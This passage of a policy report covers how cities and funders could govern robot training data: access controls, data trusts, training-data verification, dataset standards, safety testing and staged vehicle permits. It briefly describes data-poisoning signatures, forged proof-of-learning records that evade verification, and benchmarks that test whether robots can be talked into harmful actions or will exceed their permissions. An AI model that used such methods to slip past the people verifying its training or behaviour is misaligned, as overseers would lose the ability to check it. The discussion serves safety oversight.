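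The design can also require deletion and have the connector carry it out. The connector can delete files only on systems it controls, so a company that had copied them elsewhere could keep the copies. The bolt-tightening case is an illustration, and Wei and colleagues give no measurements of how well the controls work.

### How NIH controls genomic data

NIH has much more practical experience with controlled access. Its policy on sharing genomic data dates from 2014. To get data from the controlled collections, a researcher submits a request that describes the project and names the people who will use the data. The researcher's institution has to support the request. An NIH committee checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. The researcher and the institution then agree not to share the data with anyone outside the approved request and to destroy it when the project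 ends.

Users also have to protect the data on their own computers, and NIH (2025) has set common security and operating standards for the repositories that supply it. A draft policy from NIH (2025) would extend controlled access to more kinds of human data. At a minimum, a repository would have to review requests in advance, verify who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. NIH does not count registration alone as controlled access, so by its test a robot dataset behind a sign-up form would still be essentially open.

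A data holder can end access quickly. NIH gave two days' notice in its *Implementation Update* (2 April 2025) before barring institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled repositories. It also ended projects already under way, a spokesperson said in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. A robot data holder with similar terms could cut off a developer that had concealed an accident, but it could also cut off a careful developer for political reasons, which might make foreign companies reluctant to depend on the data.

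NIH finds it harder to tell whether users follow the rules. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined violations that NIH had confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Some users had done research outside their approved project or let unapproved people see the data, and others had suffered security breaches. NIH learned of these cases from progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers. It had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively, so the total number of violations is unknown. A city releasing robot data this way should budget for audits as well as a review committee.

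### When data terms extend to the model

In March 2025 NIH applied its data terms to generative AI. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on controlled genomic data, and their parameters, as "data derivatives". Approved users may train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them after the project closes. To keep a model longer, they can apply to renew the project before it expires.

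NIH set the limits because a model may memorise its training data and leak it later. The agency describes them as a temporary pause while it works out how people could share such models safely. The notice is still a useful precedent for robotics, because in it a public data holder sets rules for what developers build with its data.

Copying the rule exactly would make little sense for most robot data, because a company cannot sell a towel-folding robot if it has to delete the robot's model when the project ends. The risk of leakage also depends on the type of model. A policy that produces only motor commands probably reveals less about someone's kitchen than a model that generates video of what the robot expects to see. For most recordings, a funder could let the developer keep and sell the model on condition that the safety duties apply to both the developer and anyone who buys or licenses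 it. If the developer licensed its patient-lifting model to a hospital supplier, the supplier would also have to report injuries.

### Working on data without taking it away

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers. It used to let approved researchers download the data, but in 2024 it began moving their analysis to an online platform. This gives it more control over new work, but copies that researchers had already downloaded remain on their own systems. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported on undercover recordings in which members of a group promoting "race science" claimed to have obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence of this. Such claims are hard for a data holder to check when thousands of downloaded copies are in circulation.

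A secure platform can fail too. All of Us, a large NIH-funded American health research programme, forbids researchers to download detailed records about individual participants from its platform. Government auditors were able to start such a download by ticking a box confirming that they understood the rule, according to DHInsights. The system could not distinguish sensitive records from harmless results, so it relied on warnings and later checks. The auditors also found that the programme had rated its systems as moderate risk when genomic data called for a high rating, and that NIH had not told the operator about the national security concerns, Alder reported for FedScoop. NIH responded that the programme had other controls that compensated for the download problem.

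Checking what users take out of the platform would be even harder with robot data. A medical researcher may need to take away only a table of averages, which a reviewer can read. But a robot developer needs to take away a trained model with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they contain a memorised recording. The platform would also have to supply enough computing power to train the model. These difficulties might be worth accepting to protect video of real patients, but hardly to protect video of objects such as towels.

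### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a more ambitious arrangement for the text and images that train general AI models. A national data trust, run by a board on the public's behalf, would collect data from the internet and from paid workers. Commercial developers would pay a share of their revenue to license the data, and some of that money would go to people whose work the models depend on, such as artists. The trust could also require audits of the developers' models or limits on how the models are offered to users.

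Developers would need a reason to join the trust. A law could require companies to get the trust's permission before training commercial models on internet data. Without such a law, the trust could offer a label like Fair Trade certification, or provide data that is better documented and carries less legal risk. Chan and colleagues expect some regulation to be necessary.

They also identify ways the trust could fail. AI-generated training data could reduce developers' need for the trust, companies could lobby or corrupt its board, and a government could force it to release data for an intelligence project. A share of the royalties would make the trust less dependent on the government's budget.

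One advantage of a robot data trust is that public centres could supply it with new recordings whose rights are clear from the start. But it would have less bargaining power, since robot developers can make their own recordings or buy them elsewhere. A royalty might still work if developers paid it only after selling robots. A start-up with little money could then get the data without paying in advance, and the trust could learn from sales reports where the robots had gone.

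### How a developer could prove what it trained on

Chan and colleagues want developers in their scheme to use only the trust's data. The trust would therefore have to check that a developer used its data and no other, and that the model the developer sells is the one the trust examined.

For the first check, the trust would hide digital signatures in the data, much like canary tokens. Each signature is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an unusual input and $y_i$ is a secret response. A model trained on the data should output $y_i$ when given $x_i$, while other models should not. The idea comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to change a model's behaviour. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, altering 0.01 percent of a captioned image dataset made a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. But a developer could pass this check by training on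 both the trust's data and its own.

Proof-of-learning is meant to catch that. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training. Each consists of the model's parameters $W_i$, a list $I_i$ of the data that produced them, and the training settings $A_i$. An inspector loads one snapshot, trains it on the data listed for the next, and obtains new parameters $\tilde{W}_{i+1}$. These should be very close to the ones the developer saved:

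$$\lVert \tilde{W}_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small random differences between computers. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector checks a sample, such as the steps where the parameters changed most. The inspector also tests whether the first snapshot, $W_0$, is random. If it is not, the developer may have started with a model that had already learned from hidden data.

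*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that a developer could forge a convincing proof-of-learning record without doing the training it described. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stronger method. A model usually performs unusually well on examples it has just seen, so if a snapshot of the model shows no such improvement on the data the developer listed, the record is probably false. These checks caught all the then-published attacks on proof-of-learning, but a developer could still add a small amount of undeclared data without being noticed.

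For the last check, a cloud company could compare a digital fingerprint of the approved model with that of the model it is about to run. Chan and colleagues accept that this does not work when developers use their own hardware.

Nobody appears to have tried the full procedure on a commercial robot, and several parts would have to change. If a developer fine-tuned an existing model such as π0, the starting weights $W_0$ would not be random, so an inspector could accept the published model as the starting point and verify only the fine-tuning, which would take less computation to repeat. The fingerprint check might also be easier, since an inspector could take a robot from a warehouse and compare its installed model with the approved one. But if the robot kept learning after deployment, the model's fingerprint would change with every update.

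Hidden signatures are riskier in a robot than in a model that writes captions, because a strange arm movement beside a patient might cause harm. The inspector should therefore show the model recorded images and read the commands it produces, without letting it control a robot. The trust should also choose signatures that no real room is likely to trigger.

Requiring robots to learn only from public data would be a poor safety rule, because developers have good reasons to add recordings of their own robots and customers, especially recordings of mistakes. A funder would do better to ask developers for an honest list of their main datasets and to check suspicious claims with methods for verifying training data. Even a perfect proof would show only what the robot learned from, and a robot trained on good recordings can still make dangerous mistakes, such as dropping a person.

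### The case for open data

Most robot recordings are harmless, and keeping them open has large benefits. Researchers can compare methods fairly only on the same data. Hou and colleagues tested eight existing methods on RoboMIND 2.0 and found that those using three-dimensional information did better at two-arm tasks than those using flat images. Because the recordings are public, another laboratory can repeat or challenge the comparison without asking the Beijing centre for permission.

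Open data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen team found the mismatched commands in RoboMIND. A centre that chose its own reviewers might never have heard about the error. The 5,000 failures in the first version also help safety research, since they let people without robots study how manipulation goes wrong.

Restrictions would hurt small developers most, since a university group or start-up may have nobody to handle security rules. AMIA (2026), an American health informatics association, made a similar point about NIH's draft policy, warning that prescriptive security standards burden institutions with few resources. Putting ordinary robot data behind such controls could mainly strengthen the companies that least need public help.

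Chan and colleagues want strong controls on commercial training data but make an exception for data that improve safety. They argue that a developer has too little reason to pay for such data because everyone benefits from safer systems, so the trust should fund the data and publish them without its usual conditions. For robots, this could mean free recordings of machines stopping when a child walks in or recovering after a patient slips. Withholding these recordings to gain leverage over developers would make robots less safe.

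For ordinary recordings, the arguments for openness outweigh the case for control. Restricting towel-folding data would hinder researchers and give a government hardly any influence. The case for openness is much weaker when a recording shows an identifiable person, a private home or a factory's secrets, because publication may harm someone who gets nothing from it.

### Which recordings to restrict

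A city could therefore sort its recordings by what they reveal. At the patient-lifting station, it could publish the recordings of every dummy lift, including failed ones, under a licence such as Apache 2.0. It could share recordings of volunteers, with their faces blurred, with approved developers under a signed agreement. It could keep video of real patients on a secure platform and publish summaries of the forces and errors so that others could still learn from those lifts.

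NIH's draft policy is a starting point for deciding which data are sensitive. It covers images of the face, biometric identifiers such as voice and gait, personal health data, and location data precise to within 1,000 metres. Robot recordings need a broader rule in some respects. The draft counts gait as a biometric identifier only if someone has enrolled it in a recognition system, so a video of an elderly man walking across his kitchen might not count as sensitive because of his gait. The layout of his home could also identify him, even if his face never appeared.

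NIH would allow open release of protected data if participants explicitly agreed to it and the institution judged the risk very low. A robot centre should require both as well, because a care-home resident may agree to publication without realising that a recording shows a neighbour's medicine or the code on a door.

The safety duties would belong mainly in the signed agreement for controlled recordings. A developer that wanted the recordings of volunteers being lifted could agree to report injuries, require anyone who licensed its model to do the same, and let the city audit how it stored the data. Few developers need such recordings, and those that do are building robots that handle people, so the heaviest duties would apply where an accident could do the most harm.

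When staff are unsure about a recording, they should start with controlled access and set a date to review the decision, since they can publish the recording later if the concern proves unfounded.

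## Safety standards in data formats and entry tests

A city that funds a patient-lifting station can also refuse to pay for recordings that lack certain information and turn away robots that fail certain tests. Either rule could spread a standard beyond the station. A developer that sets up its cameras and clocks to meet the city's requirements will probably record the same way in its own laboratory, because running two systems costs more than running one. A robot maker that lowers its lifting speed to pass an entry test may keep the lower speed in the version it sells, although the test would not require it to.

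A data format helps people use recordings that others made, while an entry test checks a robot. A recording can meet the format even if it shows unsafe handling. For example, if an operator jerks a dummy upright, the sensors may be synchronised and the labels complete, but a robot trained on the recording may learn to jerk people upright.

Common formats are still worth having. Liu and colleagues cite Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset of over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Its users need to know which robot made each recording. A delivery check that compared each robot's commands with its movements could also have caught the faulty RoboMIND recordings that Alibaba's Qwen team later found.

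### Three records for each dataset

The main attempt at a common format is ISO 26264-1, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026), it covers a dataset from planning to retirement and sets requirements for quality, security and privacy. It applies to humanoids in factories, services and medicine, whether they walk or roll. It does not cover the safety of robots trained on the data.

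Liu and colleagues, who are helping to write the draft, propose that every dataset carry three records. One of these, the episode record, describes the robot's body, the scene, the task, the movement and the outcome. For a patient lift, it would give the robot's model, the height of the bed, the weight of the dummy and whether the dummy slipped. Without the outcome, a developer might train a robot on the slips as if they were good lifts.

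The physical-coherence record describes how the signals fit together, listing the clocks, the units, and each sensor's calibration and position on the robot. Liu and colleagues want later users to be able to check whether a force reading and an image belong to the same moment, but do not want to impose one method of synchronising sensors.

The lifecycle record tracks a dataset's origin, purpose and version over time, and how the producer processed and checked the data. The fields that matter most for governance are known limitations, failure information and access conditions. Under failures, a centre could write that the robot dropped the dummy in 12 of 1,000 lifts and that nobody tested wet clothing. Under access conditions, a city could list the duty to report injuries, so that anyone who received the file would see it. A signed contract would still be needed to make the duty binding.

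Liu and colleagues plan further parts for specific abilities, such as handling objects, walking and dealing with people. Each would define where an episode begins and ends, which signals it needs, and how to name its stages and describe its failures. The part on walking, for example, would require data on falls and recoveries. These parts could do more for safety than the general part, because a city can compare two centres' records of slips only if both define a slip the same way.

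The work has moved quickly, with ISO beginning the project on 9 January 2026, completing a working draft by 1 April and opening a ballot on a committee draft on 30 June. A committee draft normally still has to pass a wider vote of national standards bodies before publication. The Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026) said in April that China had "launched" the standard, which was then only a working draft.

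The Pudong announcement gives much of the credit for the project to a humanoid innovation centre in Shanghai, which national and local authorities set up jointly. According to the Pudong government's *First national-level embodied intelligence pilot lands in Pudong* (2025), the centre is also the main site of a national robot-training pilot that is meant to produce over 80 standards. A publicly backed data facility is therefore already helping to write rules that developers elsewhere may adopt.

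### What a clock error hides

Timing is the clearest case of a data requirement that bears on safety. The 20 centimetres of uncertainty that Liu and colleagues calculate for a person and a robot approaching each other is the closing speed multiplied by the timing error:

$$\Delta d = v \, \Delta t = 2\ \text{m/s} \times 0.1\ \text{s} = 0.2\ \text{m}$$

Suppose the camera tracking a nurse and the brakes of a lifting robot run on different clocks. If the log shows the nurse 50 centimetres away when braking began, the true distance could be from 30 to 70 centimetres. An investigator who knew the robot needed 40 centimetres to stop could not tell from the log whether it had braked in time. Liu and colleagues cite a larger error from mobile robotics, where an offset of 849 milliseconds between two machines led to a speed of 6.30 metres a second being estimated as 2.34.

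Chinese documents already set different timing limits. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (SAIAS) guideline for building robot datasets, *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (2024), treats everything the sensors record within one video frame as a single moment. It gives the length of a frame as 100 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, but a frame at that rate lasts 33 milliseconds. A centre that followed the guideline's figure could leave the full 20 centimetres uncertain, while the correct frame length would leave about 7.

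Beijing's economy and information technology bureau sets a stricter limit in its list of wanted datasets. For recordings of dexterous hands, it allows a timestamp error of at most 16 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 3 centimetres of movement at the same closing speed.

The Beijing list is less demanding about contact, with a minimum of 30 readings a second for every sensor, including touch. At that minimum rate, a touch sensor takes a reading every 33 milliseconds and will miss a hard knock lasting 10 milliseconds about 70 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues give 1,000 cycles a second as a common reference rate for force feedback. Recordings that are good enough to teach a robot hand to grasp may therefore be too coarse to show whether it hurt anyone.

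A later list from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), comes closer to a safety requirement. It includes a gripper dataset that must contain error labels as well as force readings. Developers can use the error labels to separate mistakes from good attempts and study the mistakes.

### China's framework and its unfinished standards

On 28 February 2026 a technical committee under China's industry ministry released the country's first standard system for humanoids and embodied AI. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The system has six parts:

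- common foundations
- brain-inspired intelligence and computing
- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

The second part covers rules on data and the last covers rules on safety, though the committee says safety and ethics should apply at every stage of the industry's development.

The system is a plan for writing standards, and the committee published a first list of 52 alongside it. SESEC gives the status of 14 related projects. Three had drafts open for comment, including one on platforms that generate robot data. Two industry standards, on data collection and on whole systems, were awaiting approval. Committees were still drafting a specification for data quality, guidelines for building data training grounds, guidelines for evaluation and general requirements for trustworthiness. A standard for managing humanoids throughout their life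 cycle was still in preliminary research.

Data standards are thus further along than safety standards, at least among these 14. The system specifications may contain some safety requirements, but the project on trustworthiness, which sounds closest to a safety standard, had no draft ready for comment. This is partly because the field is young. Officials approved work on the first national humanoid standards only in April 2025, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025).

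### Certifying a dataset

China has begun to certify robot data. Its National Robot Testing and Evaluation Center issued the first certificate for a humanoid dataset under the CR ("China Robot") product scheme, according to Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2025), a summary of a *People's Daily* article. A month earlier, a Shanghai robotics institute and 19 other institutions released a dataset standard, and the institute launched a data platform with three universities, according to the Putuo District government's *Putuo firms showcase achievements at Pujiang Innovation Forum* (2025).

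An earlier Shanghai draft gives an idea of what assessors might check. Under SAIAS's *Evaluation of humanoid robot dataset quality* (2025), the producer first hands over documents on how it collected, processed, labelled and stored the data. A dataset without proof of consent and legal compliance fails at once. The assessors then grade completeness, accuracy, consistency, timeliness and accessibility. Most of the scores are percentages:

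$$X = \frac{A}{B} \times 100$$

For timing, $B$ is the number of items in the dataset and $A$ is the number whose timestamps agree. If the timestamps agree in 9,400 of 10,000 lifts, the dataset scores 94.

The draft has a section on *anquan*, a Chinese word for both safety and security, but the section is mostly about security. It bars illegal political content, discriminatory material and stolen trade secrets from datasets, and sorts datasets into four levels of secrecy. The draft also calls for an audit and risk assessment of the collection process, which could cover the operators' physical safety. It mentions collisions only in an annex of suggestions, as one kind of event that could mark where to divide a recording.

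One of the accuracy measures could work against safety. The draft counts outliers as a sign that data may be inaccurate. Its example is a reading of 2,000 among seven others between 60 and 130, which is an outlier rate of 12.5 percent under the formula. A force sensor may produce such a spike when a robot hits someone. The draft does not tell centres to delete spikes, but its annex suggests software for filtering out abnormal frames. A centre that earned more for cleaner data would have a reason to remove the evidence of an accident. A funder that used this measure should require the centre to check each spike against the video, and to keep and label real collisions.

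None of these documents obliges a state-funded centre to certify its data. The drafters' explanatory note proposes the Shanghai standard for voluntary use and lists no trials of it. The national projects that SESEC lists are guidance documents, which the Chinese system marks with a Z in the project number. The national dataset plan calls for common quality standards, but it is unclear whether state-funded centres must meet them. A city could still require a certificate in its contract with a centre.

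It might be wise to wait before doing so. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Research on policies, regulations, and standards for high-quality embodied AI datasets* that China still needs to improve its standards for evaluating such data. They work at the southern branch of CAICT, which also surveyed the training grounds.

### Safety standards for the robots themselves

Other ISO standards deal with the robots. The last column of this table is an inference from each standard's scope.

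| Standard | What it covers | Stage in mid-2026 | What it leaves uncovered when behaviour is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Robots in industrial settings | Published | Whether a movement within the force limits is the right one |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published, with a revision in final draft | Whether behaviour learned in one home is safe in another |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft | Whether a robot that stays upright does its task safely |
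| ISO 26264-1 | Humanoid datasets | Committee draft | How a robot trained on the data behaves |

ISO 10218 has two parts and applies only to industrial environments, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance that limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person, according to the anonymous website Humanoid Liability. The site also says the standard assumes a robot will not fall over when it loses power.

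A two-legged humanoid may well fall if an emergency stop cuts its power, and if it is lifting a person, it could collapse onto them. This complicates the simplest safety rule a city could write, which is to require an emergency stop within the operator's reach. A better rule would require the robot to lower the person and settle into a stable position before cutting its power.

ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to cover machines that need active control to stay upright. But it excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that an operator steers around a data collection centre could therefore fall outside the standard until it started walking by itself. The draft also excludes use in homes and public places.

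The patient-lifting robot would fall under a different standard in each setting. While it trains alone in a closed hall, the balancing standard could apply. In someone's home, it might count as a physical assistant, one of three types of robot covered by ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), along with mobile servants and robots that carry people. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, excludes medical uses, so a hospital would need a different standard. A city that wrote "must meet ISO safety standards" into a contract would need to say which standard applies to which use.

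Even a robot that met the right standard could be dangerous. It could keep within every force limit and still lower a patient onto the spot where a wheelchair had stood during training, though the wheelchair was no longer there. Engineers program a conventional industrial robot's movements in advance and can check them for such hazards. But they cannot list everything a learned policy might do in an unfamiliar room, and retraining may change its behaviour. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the standards organisation ASTM, adds that existing standards do not cover the risks from untrained people or from the emotional effect of a humanlike machine.

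ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) identifies five areas where standards fall short: data governance and privacy, AI reliability, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification that buyers can use. It argues that poor data handling can be a direct safety problem, because incomplete data may affect how a robot understands a room or responds to people. Companies may also hesitate to share the data that others need to check a robot's safety. The five areas came out of a July 2025 workshop in Singapore with more than 140 industry representatives, so they are good evidence of what companies find missing, but they do not show that filling the gaps would prevent injuries.

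### What an entry test can show

An entry test deals with the robot's actual behaviour, which makes it the more direct way to improve safety. Its main weakness is that serious failures are rare. If a robot passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below $p$ only when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

The worked example in China's planning form for real-scene training sets a target of 99 percent success for a robot plugging in connectors. The robot would need 299 successes in a row to show this with 95 percent confidence, and a centre could run that many trials in a day or two. A patient-lifting robot would need about 30,000 lifts without a drop to show, at the same confidence level, that it drops fewer than one patient in 10,000. At two minutes a lift, that would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days at one station.

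A short test can still catch robots that fail often. Twenty lifts would expose most machines that drop the dummy one time in five. The centre should vary the bed, the dummy and the lighting, because a developer could otherwise train its robot to work only under the test conditions. It should also record which version of the model passed and repeat at least part of the test after an update.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, offer some material for such a test. Most measure ability, including EmbodiedBench, with 1,128 tasks in four environments, and RLBench, with 100 object-handling tasks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also lists several that deal with safety. SafeAgentBench tests whether a robot's language model plans tasks safely, IS-Bench tests safety as the robot interacts with its surroundings, and BadRobot tests whether the model can be talked into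 harmful actions. A robot that refuses every dangerous instruction in such tests could still grip a patient's arm too hard.

Qin and colleagues propose to measure whether people can keep control of a robot when something goes wrong. Their benchmark covers seven things:

- whether the robot uses abilities it has no permission to use
- how it behaves when its sensors or other conditions get worse
- whether it recovers safely from a failure
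- whether its rules still hold in a new setting
- whether it stays safe after an update
- how quickly a person can take over
- whether its logs are complete

Several of these would be easy to test at a lifting station. Staff could smear a camera lens and see whether the robot stops. They could also time its response to a stop command, since an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 20 centimetres in 400 milliseconds.

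The scheme has a drawback for learned robots. Qin and colleagues designed it for systems made of separate modules, each with a defined ability that software can permit or forbid. A policy that turns camera images straight into motor commands has no "lift" module to switch off. A centre would have to judge such a robot by what it does, or put a safety controller between the policy and the motors.

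### Do recordings of failure make robots safer?

The best argument that data rules can improve safety rests on recordings of failure and recovery. A control policy trained only on successful lifts may not respond correctly when a lift starts to go wrong. Suppose a lift takes $T$ time steps, and at each step the policy has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of straying from the situations in its training data. If it never returns, it will spend about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ steps astray on average. If training on recovery recordings enables it to return within $r$ steps, the average falls to about $\varepsilon T r$.

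To use invented but plausible numbers, if a lift takes 1,000 steps and the robot has a one in 10,000 chance of straying at each, the first policy, which never recovers, spends an average of 50 steps astray per lift. A policy that recovers within 20 steps spends an average of 2. The developers of the toilet-cleaning robot applied the same idea when they added recordings of human corrections.

The calculation assumes that the recovery is harmless. A robot that has learned to grab again quickly after losing its grip may save a towel, but the same movement may bruise a patient. Training on unlabelled failures can also do damage, since the robot will copy the mistakes. A funder should therefore ask for each failure to be labelled with when the trouble began and whether the recovery was safe.

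It is harder to tell whether data rules make robots less dangerous than whether they make them more successful. Qin and colleagues observe that researchers mostly score robots on whether they finish the task, and a robot can finish more often without handling people any more gently. The other evidence on data rules is also indirect. The Shanghai drafters expect their standard to save money on repeated data collection and cleaning, and the examples from Liu and colleagues concern cost, timing and reuse.

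A publicly funded centre could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by training one policy on 1,000 clean lifts and another on 900 clean lifts and 100 labelled recoveries. Each policy would then lift a dummy 500 times while sensors recorded every drop and the highest force. If the first policy dropped the dummy 20 times and the second 5 times, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The centre could repeat the comparison with badly synchronised data to see whether strict timing rules also reduce drops.

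### Fixing a format too early

Once many centres adopt a format, it is hard to change because they have bought equipment and written software to fit it. Robot learning, however, is still changing quickly. Generalist's GEN-1 model learned mainly from people wearing low-cost devices, so a rule requiring every recording to include a robot's joint positions would have excluded most of its data. ISO 26264-1 covers humanoid datasets, so a city that cited it might need another rule for recordings from people wearing devices.

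Shanghai's experience shows how soon a standard can need repair. SAIAS published its guideline for robot datasets in November 2024. The revised text drops a table of hardware for collection robots and adds rules on synthetic data, data quality and testing whether a dataset helps a model learn. The draft on evaluating datasets could age just as fast. It scores data partly by how well they match current technical trends, and the suggested scores give imitation learning 9 out of 10 and object detection 5. It also gives older recordings less weight. At the faster of its suggested rates for industrial robots, a five-year-old recording counts for

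$$e^{-0.3 \times 5} \approx 0.22$$

or about a fifth as much as a new one. That may suit a developer who wants data from the latest sensors. It makes little sense for a rare recording of a robot trapping someone's hand, which stays useful as long as robots have grippers.

Waiting also means more data to convert later, because China's centres are recording large amounts of it under different rules. Conversion gets much easier once people agree on a structure. In one workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, software cut one stage of dataset preparation from 926 seconds to 26.

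A city can limit the risk by requiring certain information instead of a particular file type. The Shanghai guideline already recommends support for several common formats. The city could ask for the robot's identity, the accuracy of the clocks, the outcome and any failure, and leave the rest to the centre. It could review these requirements every year and accept an old recording if it met the rules that applied when the centre made it.

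Keeping the raw sensor data would also help, since a centre can convert them to a better format later but cannot recover deleted readings. Keeping everything would be expensive. One teleoperation set-up that Liu and colleagues cite produces about 185 megabytes a second, or 666 gigabytes an hour, so a centre that recorded 600 hours a day could fill 400 terabytes in that time. For most centres, it would be enough to keep the raw data from every failure and collision, and from a random sample of ordinary attempts for comparison.

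## Staged permission in vehicle and robot testing zones

An entry test shows what a robot can do on one day in one building, while a testing zone spreads the decision to permit it over months or years. The developer first gets a few streets, or perhaps a single hospital ward, and hands over records of what happens there. If the records are good, the developer gets more space, but the authority can take the space back if the records are bad or the developer hides something.

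Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of staged permission. A car company eventually has to use public roads, and a government decides who may drive on them.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed tests of self-driving cars since 2014. A company first needs a permit to test with a safety driver, then another to test without one, and finally a deployment permit to offer the cars to the public. The state approved a stricter version of this scheme in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for a heavy truck. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

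Few companies get through all three stages. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that have received a permit to test without one. It describes Waymo as the only self-driving company that now has a deployment permit.

Regulators also expand permission by area. Until November 2025, Waymo could carry passengers in northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in southern California mainly in Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then enlarged both areas. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may charge for rides. It approved one Waymo application in August, more than six months after the company filed it (CPUC, 2026).

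Meeting the mileage rule is limited evidence of safety, for the same reason that a short entry test cannot show that a robot rarely drops people. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. The miles do give the developer time to find common faults and the DMV a record to review, but most of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case.

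### Why disengagement counts mislead

California is best known for its annual disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails or the safety driver takes over because continuing would be unsafe. The latest release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

Miles per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank companies when one of them reports only a few disengagements. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six in about 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. That put Baidu ahead, but chance alone could produce six disengagements if its true rate were anywhere from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's figure.

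More data would not fix the other problems. Each company decides which takeovers count as necessary for safety. A company that tests at night in crowded streets will have more takeovers than one that tests in a quiet suburb. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will also look worse than one that tells them to wait, which is dangerous because a driver who knows that takeovers hurt the company's ranking may hesitate.

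The counts also leave out most of the driving that now matters. Nearly half of the latest test miles had no safety driver to take over. The testing reports exclude Waymo's commercial trips, and the Assembly committee puts the company's total since 2023 at 61.5 million miles.

The 2026 rules shift the emphasis to system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, in which a car stops and cannot move on. It is harder for a company to avoid reporting these by defining them narrowly. A patient-lifting station could record close equivalents: failed grips, sudden changes in force, and each time the robot froze while holding someone. It should still record takeovers, since they show where the robot performs poorly, but ranking developers by them would be a mistake.

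### What Cruise did not show the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car braked hard and stopped with the woman underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, but in this case it caused serious injury.

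Cruise met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. According to California DMV's suspension order (2023), the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. It received the footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension.

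The order gives two separate grounds. The first is the car's behaviour: the collision happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might make the same mistake. The second is the omission, which the DMV treated as a risk to the public in its own right because it delayed the department's assessment of the cars. A robot data centre could copy the second ground with a contract that lets it withdraw access for concealing an injury, even if the robot turns out to be safe.

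Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that Cruise officials had not set out to deceive anyone (Fortune, 2024). The firm said staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had then failed to point out the dragging. It published its findings while still reviewing documents, and it could not interview some employees, partly because Cruise had laid people off (Stanford CIS, 2024). The finding on intent is therefore weaker than the finding that Cruise told officials too little.

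A year later, in September 2024, the federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its reports under the federal crash-reporting order. In November Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that would spare it a trial if it kept to the terms. In December GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the remaining work into its driver-assistance systems.

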